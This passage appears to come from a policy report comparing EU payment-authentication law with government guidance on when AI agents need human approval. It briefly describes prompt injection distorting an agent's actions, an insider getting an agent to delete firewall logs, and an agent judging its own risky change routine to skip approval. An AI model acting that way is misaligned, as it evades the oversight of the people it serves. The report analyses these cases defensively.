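The sources agree least on whether the number of prompts affects how carefully people review them. Developers say that too many prompts make them careless, and the reports of damaged files are consistent with this. But in Yan's experiment, the groups with fewer prompts were no stricter about the ones they saw. Eighteen prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. None of these experiments followed people through weeks of ordinary work, when approval fatigue would do the most harm.

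All of the experiments also contained far more trouble than real life:

| Experiment | People | How often something was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yan | 113 | 7 of 18 actions |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 | 6 of 12 requests |
| Zhou and colleagues | 48 | 6 of 7 trials |
| Li and colleagues | 16 | 4 of the 6 tasks comparing prompts |

These experiments may overstate how often people would catch a bad request at work, where one might appear only once a month. Participants saw one every minute or two, which gave them good reason to stay alert. But they weren't risking their own money or files, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

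Comparisons between designs are more reliable than the absolute rates because people in the same experiment faced the same artificial conditions. But each design has been tested in only one experiment, usually run by its inventors. This evidence is enough to justify requiring a prompt to show the recipient, the amount or the files affected, but not enough for a standard to prescribe a particular screen design.

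## Payment law: confirmation tied to an amount and a payee

Since September 2019, EU law has required payers to confirm electronic payments, with a list of exemptions. Banks and other payment providers must apply a check called strong customer authentication, and they report how much fraud occurs with and without it, which provides evidence from billions of real payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out how the check works.

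The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. A breach of one must not compromise the other. This is harder when someone shops and approves on the same phone, so providers must add protections such as separate secure environments on the phone. Valid proofs produce an authentication code, which the provider accepts only once. After at most five failed attempts in a row, the provider must block further attempts, at least temporarily.

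An AI agent with a saved password would also need the phone or the fingerprint to complete this check, but it might be able to click through a WebMCP dialog by itself.

### Dynamic linking

The two proofs establish who is paying but not what they agreed to. For online payments, the regulation therefore adds a requirement called dynamic linking, which has four parts:

1. The payer is aware of the amount and the payee.
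2. The code is specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The provider accepts the code only for the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
4. Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

If a shopper approves a payment of €84 to a bookshop and malware then replaces the bookshop's account with a criminal's, the authentication code no longer matches the payment, so the bank must refuse the payment. The bank must also protect the payment details shown on the screen. Otherwise, the malware could show the bookshop's name while requesting a code for a payment to the criminal.

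Under the regulation, one code can also cover a batch of payments, but it is then specific to the total and to the listed payees. If a hotel blocks an amount on a card before the final bill is known, the code is specific to the blocked amount.

The payment provider enforces these rules, so they hold even if the shop's website or the customer's software is faulty. The regulation lets providers use one-time passwords, digital signatures or other cryptographic methods, as long as a payment fails if its amount or payee is changed.

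### When a provider may skip the check

Asking about every payment would be tedious, so the regulation exempts several kinds. A provider may always ask anyway.

- **Small online payments.** The limit is €30. In addition, the customer's earlier online payments since the last check must total no more than €100 or number no more than five.
- **Contactless payments in shops.** The limit is €50, with a running total of €150 or a count of five.
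- **Trusted payees.** A customer can keep a list of payees who need no check. Creating or changing the list requires one.
- **Recurring payments.** For a series of equal payments to one payee, the provider checks the first and any change to the series.
- **Low-risk online payments.** A provider with little fraud can skip the check on payments of up to €500 if its real-time analysis finds nothing suspicious, such as unusual spending or signs of malware.

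Other exemptions cover parking and transport machines, transfers between a customer's own accounts at one provider, and secure corporate payment systems.

The exemption for low-risk payments has to be earned. The lower a provider's fraud rate, the larger the payments it can let through:

| Largest payment without a check | Highest fraud rate allowed, cards | Highest fraud rate allowed, bank transfers |
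|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The rate is the value of fraudulent online payments divided by the value of all online payments of that type over 90 days. It includes payments that went through the check, and it counts stolen money even if the provider later recovers it. A provider that exceeds its limit must tell the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it must stop using the exemption for that size of payment until its rate has been back within the limit for a quarter. An auditor reviews the figures every year, and must come from outside the company in the first year and at least every third year after that.

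No comparable rule applies to AI agents. Anthropic publishes how many dangerous actions Claude Code's classifier misses, but no outside body has set a miss rate at which the company would have to bring back permission prompts.

### Three purchases

A customer buys an €18 e-book after making four online purchases of €26 each since the last check. The earlier purchases total €104, so a provider that uses the €100 limit must check again. A provider that counts payments instead may skip the check, since four is within the limit of five.

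A customer buys a €220 coat by card from an unfamiliar shop. If nothing looks unusual, a provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% may let the payment through without asking the customer to confirm it. A provider with a rate of 0.10% must ask, because it can use the exemption only up to €100. If the order came from an abnormal location, both providers would have to ask.

A customer who buys a €2,400 sofa from a new seller by bank transfer has to confirm the amount and the seller, because the payment is too large for the low-value and low-risk exemptions. If the seller then adds €50 for delivery, the code from the first confirmation is no longer valid and the customer must confirm again. But if the customer puts the seller on the trusted list, the provider could later let through an €8,000 payment to that seller without asking for confirmation, because the trusted-list exemption has no upper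 limit.

### What happened to fraud

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, and the European Central Bank (ECB), puts fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024. That was about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

The benefit is clearest for card payments, where the 2024 fraud rate within the area was twice as high without the check as with it. This isn't a controlled comparison. Providers tend to skip the check on payments they consider safe, which makes it look less effective than it is. Criminals look for payments likely to escape the check, which makes it look more effective.

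When it announced the report, the EBA (2025) highlighted that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require the check, than for domestic payments. Missing checks can't explain the whole difference, because payments outside the area had much more fraud even when the customer completed the check.

Exemptions differ in how well they work. For online card payments without the check, the EBA and ECB give these fraud rates for the second half of 2024:

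| Reason for skipping the check | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee | 0.02% |
| Low risk, by the provider's analysis | 0.08% |
| Low value | 0.11% |
| Merchant charges the card under an earlier agreement | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |

The rate for all online card payments in 2024 was 0.091%. A provider with that average rate would qualify only for the €100 tier.

Payments to trusted payees, whom the customer has named in advance, had the lowest fraud rate. For bank transfers, however, the same exemption had a higher fraud rate than transfers overall, possibly because a criminal who persuades someone to add a payee to the list can then take several payments without another check. Low-value payments had a higher fraud rate than average, so a small amount doesn't by itself make a payment safe, although it limits the damage from each one.

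Fraud on bank transfers was higher with the check than without it. The EBA and ECB attribute this to providers applying the check to larger and riskier transfers, while many exempt transfers go between a person's own accounts, where a thief has little to gain.

### When the payer believes the criminal

Dynamic linking stops a criminal from changing a payment after the customer approves it. It doesn't help when the criminal persuades the customer to approve the wrong payment. For example, a caller pretends to be from the bank and says the customer's savings are at risk. The customer sees the amount and the payee, believes the transfer will protect the money and confirms it.

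This kind of deception accounted for 74% of the value of bank transfer fraud in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Total transfer fraud also rose, to €2.5 billion, so losses from deceived payers grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion. Deception accounted for only about 9% of the value of online card fraud, because criminals there mostly use stolen card details.

A well-designed permission prompt for an agent would have the same weakness. It can show the right recipient and amount to a user who has already accepted a false reason for paying, whether that reason came from a caller or from an injected instruction that the agent repeated.

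### Who pays when something goes wrong

A provider that uses an exemption to avoid asking the user for confirmation becomes liable for any unauthorised payment that follows. This gives it a reason to choose carefully when to use one.

Customers bear much more of the loss from fraud once they have confirmed a payment. In 2024, they bore about 85% of losses from bank transfer fraud, compared with 38% for card payments. The EBA and ECB suggest that some providers may treat every payment that passed the check as authorised by the customer. The EBA and ECB reject that assumption because a person can complete the check without genuinely agreeing to the payment. Austrian providers bore about 40% of transfer losses, while in most countries customers bore more than 80%.

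A rule for agents would create similar incentives. If confirming an action made the user fully responsible for it, platforms would have a reason to ask too often and explain too little. Making platforms liable for harmful actions they ran without asking would give them a reason to classify actions correctly.

### The cost of abandoned purchases

Some shoppers abandon a purchase when they reach a check, because their phone is in another room or the code doesn't arrive. The EBA and ECB report has no figures on how often this happens, so it shows the benefit of the check but omits one of its main drawbacks.

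Shops care about abandoned purchases because even a few can cancel out what the check saves in fraud. Suppose a shop sells €1,000 of goods online, with fraud at 0.1% of sales and a profit margin of 10%. If the check halves the fraud, it saves 50 cents. The shop's profit is €100, so losing one sale in 200 also costs it 50 cents, and with any more abandonment the check costs more than it saves. This rough calculation assumes that every abandoned sale is lost for good and ignores the distress that fraud causes. Still, it shows why a payment rule needs exemptions, and why the lack of public data on abandonment matters to anyone who wants to copy the rule.

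### The EU's new payment regulation

A new Payment Services Regulation would make providers cover some of the losses of deceived customers. Negotiators reached a deal in November 2025, and member states' ambassadors approved it in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its formal position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). A European Parliament committee backed it on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

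The regulation is therefore close to adoption but not yet law. Most of it would apply only 21 months after it enters into force, according to Finologee, a company that sells compliance software. That means late 2028 at the earliest.

Three changes bear on confirmation:

- Customers tricked by someone posing as their bank would get a refund within 15 business days, subject to conditions.
- Providers would have to check that the payee's name matches the account number before every transfer. This makes the payee on the screen more informative, since few people can recognise an account number.
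- A provider without robust fraud prevention would have to cover its customers' losses in full, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users*.

The EU is keeping the check, but a customer's confirmation will no longer always determine who pays. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the new text also clarifies when the check applies to payments that a merchant starts. Purchases by agents may raise similar questions, since the customer is often absent there too.

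### Signed mandates for agents that shop

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adapts dynamic linking to agents. Google developed it and has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that writes login standards and certifies products that meet them. The protocol relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may buy. Anyone who checks the signature can detect a later change to the record.

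A mandate can start open, with limits but no final purchase, and then close at the checkout. According to Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, a closed mandate records authorisation for a specific amount and a finalised checkout. The steps between opening and closing depend on whether the user is present.

Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for no more than €150. If they are present, the agent fills the basket and shows them the seller and the total, say €138. The mandate they sign covers only that purchase. If the seller then raises the price to €145, the signature no longer matches the purchase.

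A user who expects to be asleep when concert tickets go on sale can sign the limits beforehand: this concert, two tickets, at most €150. The agent later finds the tickets for €138 and closes the mandate itself. The other parties to the payment can compare the purchase with the signed limits. A price of €155 would exceed the maximum, so the agent would need new permission.

Google added support in AP2 version 0.2 for purchases made when the user isn't present. Its example is buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates that release to 28 April. The specification isn't final, and according to AP2's site, two FIDO working groups, one on agent authentication and one on payments, will continue standardising it. Few businesses seem to use it so far. Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a guide from a company that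 tests whether websites are ready for agents, rated adoption as "early pilots" in July, with a flat trend.

Signed limits are a big improvement on an instruction in a prompt because compaction can't erase them and a prompt injection can't raise the €150 maximum. An injection could still steer the agent towards a bad purchase within the limits, such as tickets with no view of the stage. A signature proves that the user approved the limits, but not that they thought about them. Someone who signs "anything under €500 from any shop" has given the agent much the same freedom as "Always allow".

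Such a broad mandate would also fit poorly with current EU law, because dynamic linking requires a specific payee, and even a batch approval has to name its payees. A mandate for one named seller and a fixed amount would fit much better. The nearest existing practice is a merchant charging a card under an earlier agreement, where the customer completes the check once, when making the agreement. Those payments had a fraud rate of 0.12%, above the average for online card payments. This suggests that one careful confirmation at the start isn't enough protection for everything that follows, but it doesn't prove that advance permission is unsafe, since subscriptions and similar charges differ from ordinary shopping in many ways.

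### The American right to undo an error

American contract law has an older rule that encourages confirmation without requiring it. Section 10 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model state law, lets a person cancel the result of a mistake made while dealing with someone else's automated system if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

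Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 and orders 11 monitors. If the website showed the order and let the shopper edit it, the shopper can't cancel under this rule. If the order went through at once, the shopper can cancel, but only if they promptly notify the seller on discovering the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the goods and have not benefited from them. A seller can't remove this right in its terms and conditions, since the parties may not vary the rule by agreement, as the District of Columbia's version, published by Justia, states.

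Sellers can therefore skip the confirmation page if they accept that buyers will cancel some mistaken orders. This avoids having to define which purchases are risky enough to need a prompt, since each seller can decide whether prompting buyers is worth the cancellations it would prevent.

The rule is an imperfect fit for AI shopping agents. It protects individuals against their own errors in dealing with the other side's system. Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, the state's version of the section, refers to "an error made by the individual". If the shopper correctly asks for one monitor and their own agent orders 11, the error is the agent's, so it's doubtful that the section applies. The seller may also have offered a review page that the agent clicked through without the shopper seeing it. A legislature could extend the right to such cases, but sellers would then bear the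 cost of faulty agents they didn't choose.

### Deleting files and sending messages

Dynamic linking also suits other agent actions, and OpenClaw already does something similar for commands. An approval to send a message could cover only the given recipients, text and attachments, and an approval to delete files could cover only the listed files.

The service that carries out the action could also run the check, as banks do. A mail provider could ask its customer to confirm through a phone app that the agent can't operate. This works for online services, but no outside company controls access to files on the user's own computer, so the operating system or filesystem would have to run the check there.

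Running limits would also be useful. Payment law allows a few small payments and then requires confirmation again, even if each payment was harmless. A mail service that allowed five deletions between confirmations would have stopped Yue's agent at the sixth. Trusted lists would work for messages too, and would give ChatGPT and Unify the setting for new recipients that they lack. But a payment to a trusted payee can only be too large or unnecessary, while a message to a trusted colleague can contain a confidential file meant for someone else, so the list would need to limit content as well as recipients.

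The euro thresholds have no good equivalent for agent actions other than payments. The amount of a payment is a fair guide to the possible loss. The number of files deleted is a poor guide, because losing one thesis can matter more than losing 1,000 newsletters. A confirmation prompt can also show an amount and a payee in one line, whereas a user may have to read a whole message to see what is wrong with it.

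Earned exemptions would be harder still. Banks learn about fraud because customers notice missing money and complain, and the law defines how to calculate the fraud rate. Users may never notice a deleted file or a leaked document, and agent platforms have no common definition of a harmful action. A standard could begin by requiring platforms to count confirmed cases in the same way, but setting thresholds like those for payments would take years of such data.

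Refunds are the part of payment law that applies least well to other agent actions. A bank can return stolen money, which leaves its customer roughly where they started. A storage service that keeps deleted files for 30 days can similarly restore them. Compensation for a leaked message could give platforms a reason to be careful, but it couldn't undo the disclosure.

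## Government guidance and the EU AI Act on human approval

Governments have been much less exact about human approval for AI agents than EU law is about payments. EU payment law specifies when a bank must ask its customer for approval, what the customer must see and what the approval covers. Most of what governments have published on agents is advice, and the main binding text, Article 14 of the EU AI Act, doesn't cover the agents most people would use for their own email and shopping.

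### The Five Eyes guidance

The most widely backed official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the guidance's release on 1 May.

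The agencies wrote for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. They are cautious about agents in general, and advise organisations to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. Human approval is therefore a second line of defence around agents that should already have little power. The agencies recommend that organisations:

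- prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without a person's prior approval;
- add approval checkpoints where an error would be costly, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records;
- hold any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed it;
- classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards to match.

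The rule about logs is the most precise, and one of the agencies' scenarios shows the reason for it. A company gives an agent broad write access so it can install software updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the software had held the log deletion for review, someone could have caught it.

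The approver would have to be someone other than the insider, who made the request and would have confirmed it. The agencies don't specify whether the approver should be the person who gave the agent its task or someone independent. This distinction matters a great deal in a company, but with a personal agent, the person who assigns the task is nearly always the one who approves it.

### Why the agent shouldn't decide when to ask

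The agencies want decisions about when approval is needed to be "determined by system designers or operators, not delegated to the agentic AI system". They don't give a reason next to this recommendation, but the risks they describe elsewhere suggest one. An agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots, and if it also judged which changes needed approval, it could rate this one as routine. A misread request or, as AWS had warned, a prompt injection could also distort both the action and the agent's judgement about whether to ask for approval.

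It's unclear whether OpenAI's browser agents met this standard, since OpenAI wrote the confirmation policy but left the model to apply it. Leaving that to the model would be acceptable only under a looser reading of the guidance.

The agencies suggest, as an additional safeguard, using a second agent to check new tasks against policy, but they don't accept a model as a replacement for a person when an action is high-impact. A company that followed the guidance could use Claude Code's auto mode for routine commands, but would need "ask" or "deny" rules for the rest.

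CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* described deciding which actions need human approval as a job for system designers. The agencies' own wording also allows operators to decide. In a company, the operator may be a security team with good reasons for its choices, but with OpenClaw it is usually the user, who can turn off every prompt. The recommendation takes the decision away from the model without setting minimum approval requirements for designers or operators.

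### What the agencies leave undefined

The agencies never define "high impact", which is the largest gap in their guidance, and their examples help only a little. Yue's agent deleted old mail, and whether that mail counted as "critical records" depends on what it contained. Network egress, read literally, includes every web search. One company might require approval for all outgoing traffic and another only for bulk file transfers, and both could say they had followed the advice.

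The agencies also say little about what the approver should see. They are more specific about what an approval covers, but don't fully settle it. They recommend cryptographically signed commands and fresh credentials for privileged actions, and they warn against relying on old permissions. In their example, a customer support agent keeps using access decisions made when it started up, so an attacker who has compromised one of its components can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. An "Always allow" button creates a similar risk.

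The agencies want agents to stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. This suggests that silence shouldn't count as consent, although the agencies don't say so directly.

They acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but they don't discuss approval fatigue. They also recommend "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps" among the controls to build into an agent's workflow. Requiring approval at every step would swamp reviewers with prompts, so how well a company sorts actions by impact matters more than how many checkpoints it has.

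### What companies told NIST

The US government's main work on agent standards is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, supports industry-led standards and open protocols for agents. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the initiative isn't binding, but that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement requirements and regulators' expectations.

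NIST had already opened a consultation on agent security in January. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), it asked for concrete examples and practices that could inform technical guidelines. It received more than 80 substantive responses, which Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised in *Securing AI Agent Systems* for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank.

Several companies, including ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, wanted human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. Few people would object to a confirmation prompt there. Smaller, more frequent actions are harder to decide, and the general principle doesn't settle which of them need approval.

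Other respondents were more concerned with where to enforce the rule. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argued for at least one deterministic layer outside the model, meaning ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input. Two policy organisations cited research in which attackers who adapted their methods got past model defences more than 90% of the time. Newer models resist attacks much better, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show, but they still fail sometimes. An outside layer is a sensible precaution for a payment or a permanent deletion, even if the model rarely makes a mistake.

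Anthropic (2026) was warier of approval rules. In its March submission, it called approval of individual actions "an important backstop" but warned that people stop paying attention when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It preferred having users review a plan before work starts, and training models to ask when they are unsure and flag irreversible actions. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns, more than twice its rate on the simplest ones.

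Those figures show that the model asks more often when work is harder, but not that it asks before the actions that would do the most damage. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always stop at the right moments, and that whether an action is consequential can depend on information the model doesn't have.

This puts Anthropic partly at odds with the Five Eyes agencies, which published their advice two months later. Anthropic argues that letting the model judge when to ask can work better than blanket approval under a fixed rule. The agencies don't want the agent to decide when approval is required. The two approaches are compatible as long as the model can ask more often than the designer's list of actions requires, but can't replace the list with its own judgement.

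A confirmation prompt can be useful even when nothing has malfunctioned. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to delete last month's emails and a certain person's emails. The user means only messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. The agent has permission to delete mail, and no attacker is involved. A prompt showing how many messages would be deleted might have revealed the misunderstanding.

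### Whether approval can be standardised

Anthropic also advised NIST to concentrate on evaluating models. It argued that product controls, such as approval screens, depend on the users and the setting and are harder to standardise from outside. This is true of screen designs, and a standard for them would soon be out of date. But a tester can check whether a payment goes through before anyone has approved it, whatever the screen looks like. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument too, because it builds products that a rule requiring approval would cover.

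By contrast, a joint response published by the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2026) called on NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into "specific, testable practices". For coding agents, these would include named roles, such as a code owner and a security reviewer, and approval gates for the agent's contributions. Naming the roles would help settle who has to approve, which the Five Eyes agencies left open.

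Trade associations mostly asked for voluntary guidance without prescribed methods. ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that making guidance voluntary matters much in the long run. Courts may treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, government buyers may require it, and insurers may ask about it. If that happened to a confirmation standard, developers would find it hard to avoid following a poorly chosen list of actions requiring confirmation, even though no law imposed it.

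They also warn that a required enforcement layer could favour companies whose products already match it. Several respondents sell identity or security software, and some promoted their own approach as the basis for a standard. Their arguments may still be right, but their commercial interest is a reason for a standard to specify the result and leave the method open.

In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Respondents widely agreed that agents create new security threats and that established security practices need adapting. The roles they suggested for government included implementation guidance, information-sharing and promoting standards.

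### NIST's autumn publications

NIST is also working on agent identity, meaning how a service can tell which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. In a concept paper open for comment until April, NIST asked how organisations could keep accountability for agent actions "tied to human approval", according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. NIST then published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October, the second post in a series on identity, authentication and authorisation for agents.

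Identity matters to confirmation because a record that "the user approved" is of little use if nobody can establish which user, which agent and which action. But verifying identity doesn't show that the user approved the action. A mail service could be certain that a request came from Yue's agent without knowing whether Yue had agreed to it.

In November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with a focus on agents and ways to reduce the damage. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft defines terms for other standards and practice guides to use. These terms could help a standards body describe the attacks that user confirmation should withstand, but they don't require any product to include it.

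The November draft refers to "SI systems", which can be misleading. In September President Trump signed an executive order that renamed AI "super intelligence" across the federal government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the change applied to the department's emails, speeches, websites and official titles but not to legal language.

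NIST's AI centre, which ran the January consultation, has also changed its name, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial systems. Its work still covers ordinary AI agents, not only machines more intelligent than people.

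### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

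None of these measures requires a product to get its user's confirmation. Internal controls are usually a company's checks on its own conduct, such as rules on who may release a model and who reviews that decision. The January standards could include a rule about agents' actions, but nothing in the announced commitments suggests they will. An auditor might still examine whether a company follows its published confirmation policy.

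A government task force is putting the Accord into practice, and its plan may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. That body could write a confirmation rule if its members wanted one. Unless the body admitted more companies, the rule would not cover Amazon, whose Bedrock service leaves confirmation to developers, or open-source agents such as OpenClaw.

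### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. One high-risk group is AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The other is AI intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, grading exams, credit scoring, running critical infrastructure, policing and border control.

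Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
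- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These are powers to supervise and intervene. With one exception, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve an action before it happens. A hiring agent could reject 200 applicants overnight and arguably comply with the article, provided that a trained recruiter could monitor the agent, stop it and reverse the rejections. (EU data protection law separately restricts decisions of this kind that involve no human at all.)

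This design suits irreversible actions less well. If an agent in a power plant is about to shut down equipment and the damage would be permanent, overriding it helps only before it acts. A provider might have to add an approval step to make oversight effective, but the article leaves the provider to decide, based on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

The stop button requirement would have helped Yue most directly, because a working stop control doesn't depend on the model reading a message and acting on it.

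The warning on automation bias offers weaker protection. The problem is real, since people who oversee a mostly reliable system learn to trust it. But a provider only has to make it possible for overseers to remain aware of this tendency, and the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues gives little reason to think that awareness makes people more careful. More informative prompts, like those Hossain and colleagues tested, would probably help more.

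### The two-person check

The exception concerns remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face check that unlocks a phone.

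If a camera system matches a passer-by to a photograph of a missing person, two trained people must independently examine and confirm the match before anyone approaches the passer-by because of it. This requirement is much closer to a confirmation rule than the rest of Article 14 because it specifies the event that triggers it, sets the number of approvals and blocks any action until they are given.

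A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each had a 60% chance of catching a bad match and their errors were independent, they would catch 84% together. If each caught only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they would catch about 25%, so doubling the number of reviewers is an expensive way to make up for inattentive ones. The actual gain will be smaller because both reviewers see the same blurred photograph and their errors will overlap.

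EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

### Two personal agents outside the Act

Article 14 normally wouldn't apply to an inbox agent like Yue's, because tidying personal mail isn't on the Annex III list and the software isn't a safety component of a regulated product. That would be true even if the agent permanently deleted years of correspondence. If a company sold a similar agent to sort job applications arriving by email, it would probably be high-risk, because filtering applications is on the list.

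If a shopping agent orders a €2,400 sofa from an unfamiliar seller, payment law may require the buyer to confirm the transfer, but buying furniture isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. If the seller offers credit and a lender uses AI to assess whether the buyer can repay, the lender's system is high-risk, but the shopping agent still isn't.

The Act classifies hiring and lending software by its intended purpose, while a confirmation rule applies to particular actions, such as deleting something, spending money or sending private data. A general-purpose agent can do all of these even if none of its intended uses appear in Annex III.

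This is a reasonable choice for a law concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and with decisions that organisations make about them. But it means that to extend Article 14 to personal agents, legislators would have to decide whether "personal assistant" is itself a high-risk use. Classifying it that way would impose a large set of duties on software that mostly does harmless things. A separate rule about certain actions would be narrower.

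### Later dates and late standards

Article 14 was due to apply to the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed this year to postpone the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The delay was partly because the supporting standards weren't ready. Article 14 describes what an overseer must be able to do, but not how a tester would measure it. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to specify that. Their standards are voluntary, but companies have a strong incentive to follow them. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

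The draft standard prEN 18229-1 covers human oversight, logging and transparency. CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for the AI Act standards. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, including fewer rounds of voting for delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

Even a good oversight standard is unlikely to specify what a confirmation prompt should show before an agent sends an email, because it has to cover systems as different as exam graders and medical devices. Its methods for testing whether a person can understand and stop a system could still help anyone writing a rule for agents.

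### Singapore and China

Singapore has gone further in naming the actions that need approval. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints and gives examples of four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
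- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work;
- limits chosen by the user, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Organisations face no penalty for ignoring this advice. The list is much easier to apply than the phrase "high impact", but it is so broad that, read literally, it would require approval for a one-line email saying "thanks". The framework says that too many alerts can tire reviewers, and it recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time. User-set limits work better for payments than for messages.

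In March 2026, as OpenClaw spread quickly in China, a vulnerability-reporting platform run by the country's industry ministry issued security advice for OpenClaw users. It recommended a second confirmation or human approval for important operations, including deleting files, sending data and changing system settings. Although written for one product, the advice covers the operations that matter most on a personal computer.

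China's internet regulator and two other government bodies followed in May with a general policy on agents. It calls for boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation and those that an agent may make alone. These categories are a sensible structure for a confirmation rule, and the first goes beyond what most prompts offer. But the policy doesn't assign particular actions to them.

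| Document | Does it name actions that need approval? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Yes, as examples: system resets, network egress, deleting critical records or logs | Advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only acting on a remote biometric match | Law, from December 2027 for listed uses |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, as examples: deleting data permanently, sending communications, making payments, editing sensitive data | Advice |
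| China's OpenClaw advice | Yes: deleting files, sending data, changing system settings | Advice |
| China's general policy on agents | No, only categories of decision | Government policy |

All three sets of advice cover deletion and some way of sending data out. Only Singapore's list includes payments by name, perhaps because the other advice focuses on the security of computer systems. The overlap would give a standards body a reasonable starting list, but the body would still have to separate risky actions from routine ones of the same type, such as paying a new supplier from paying a monthly subscription, or leaking a contract from sending a thank-you note.

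## Agent control specifications and the wording of a testable rule

Government advice identifies some agent actions that need a person's approval, but developers still have to implement that advice in software. In 2026, two groups published specifications to help with this, within a week of each other and under nearly the same name. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a format for writing policies on agents' actions, with a program that applies them. The Agent Control Standard, now run by OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance, defines the messages between an agent and a separate program that supervises it.

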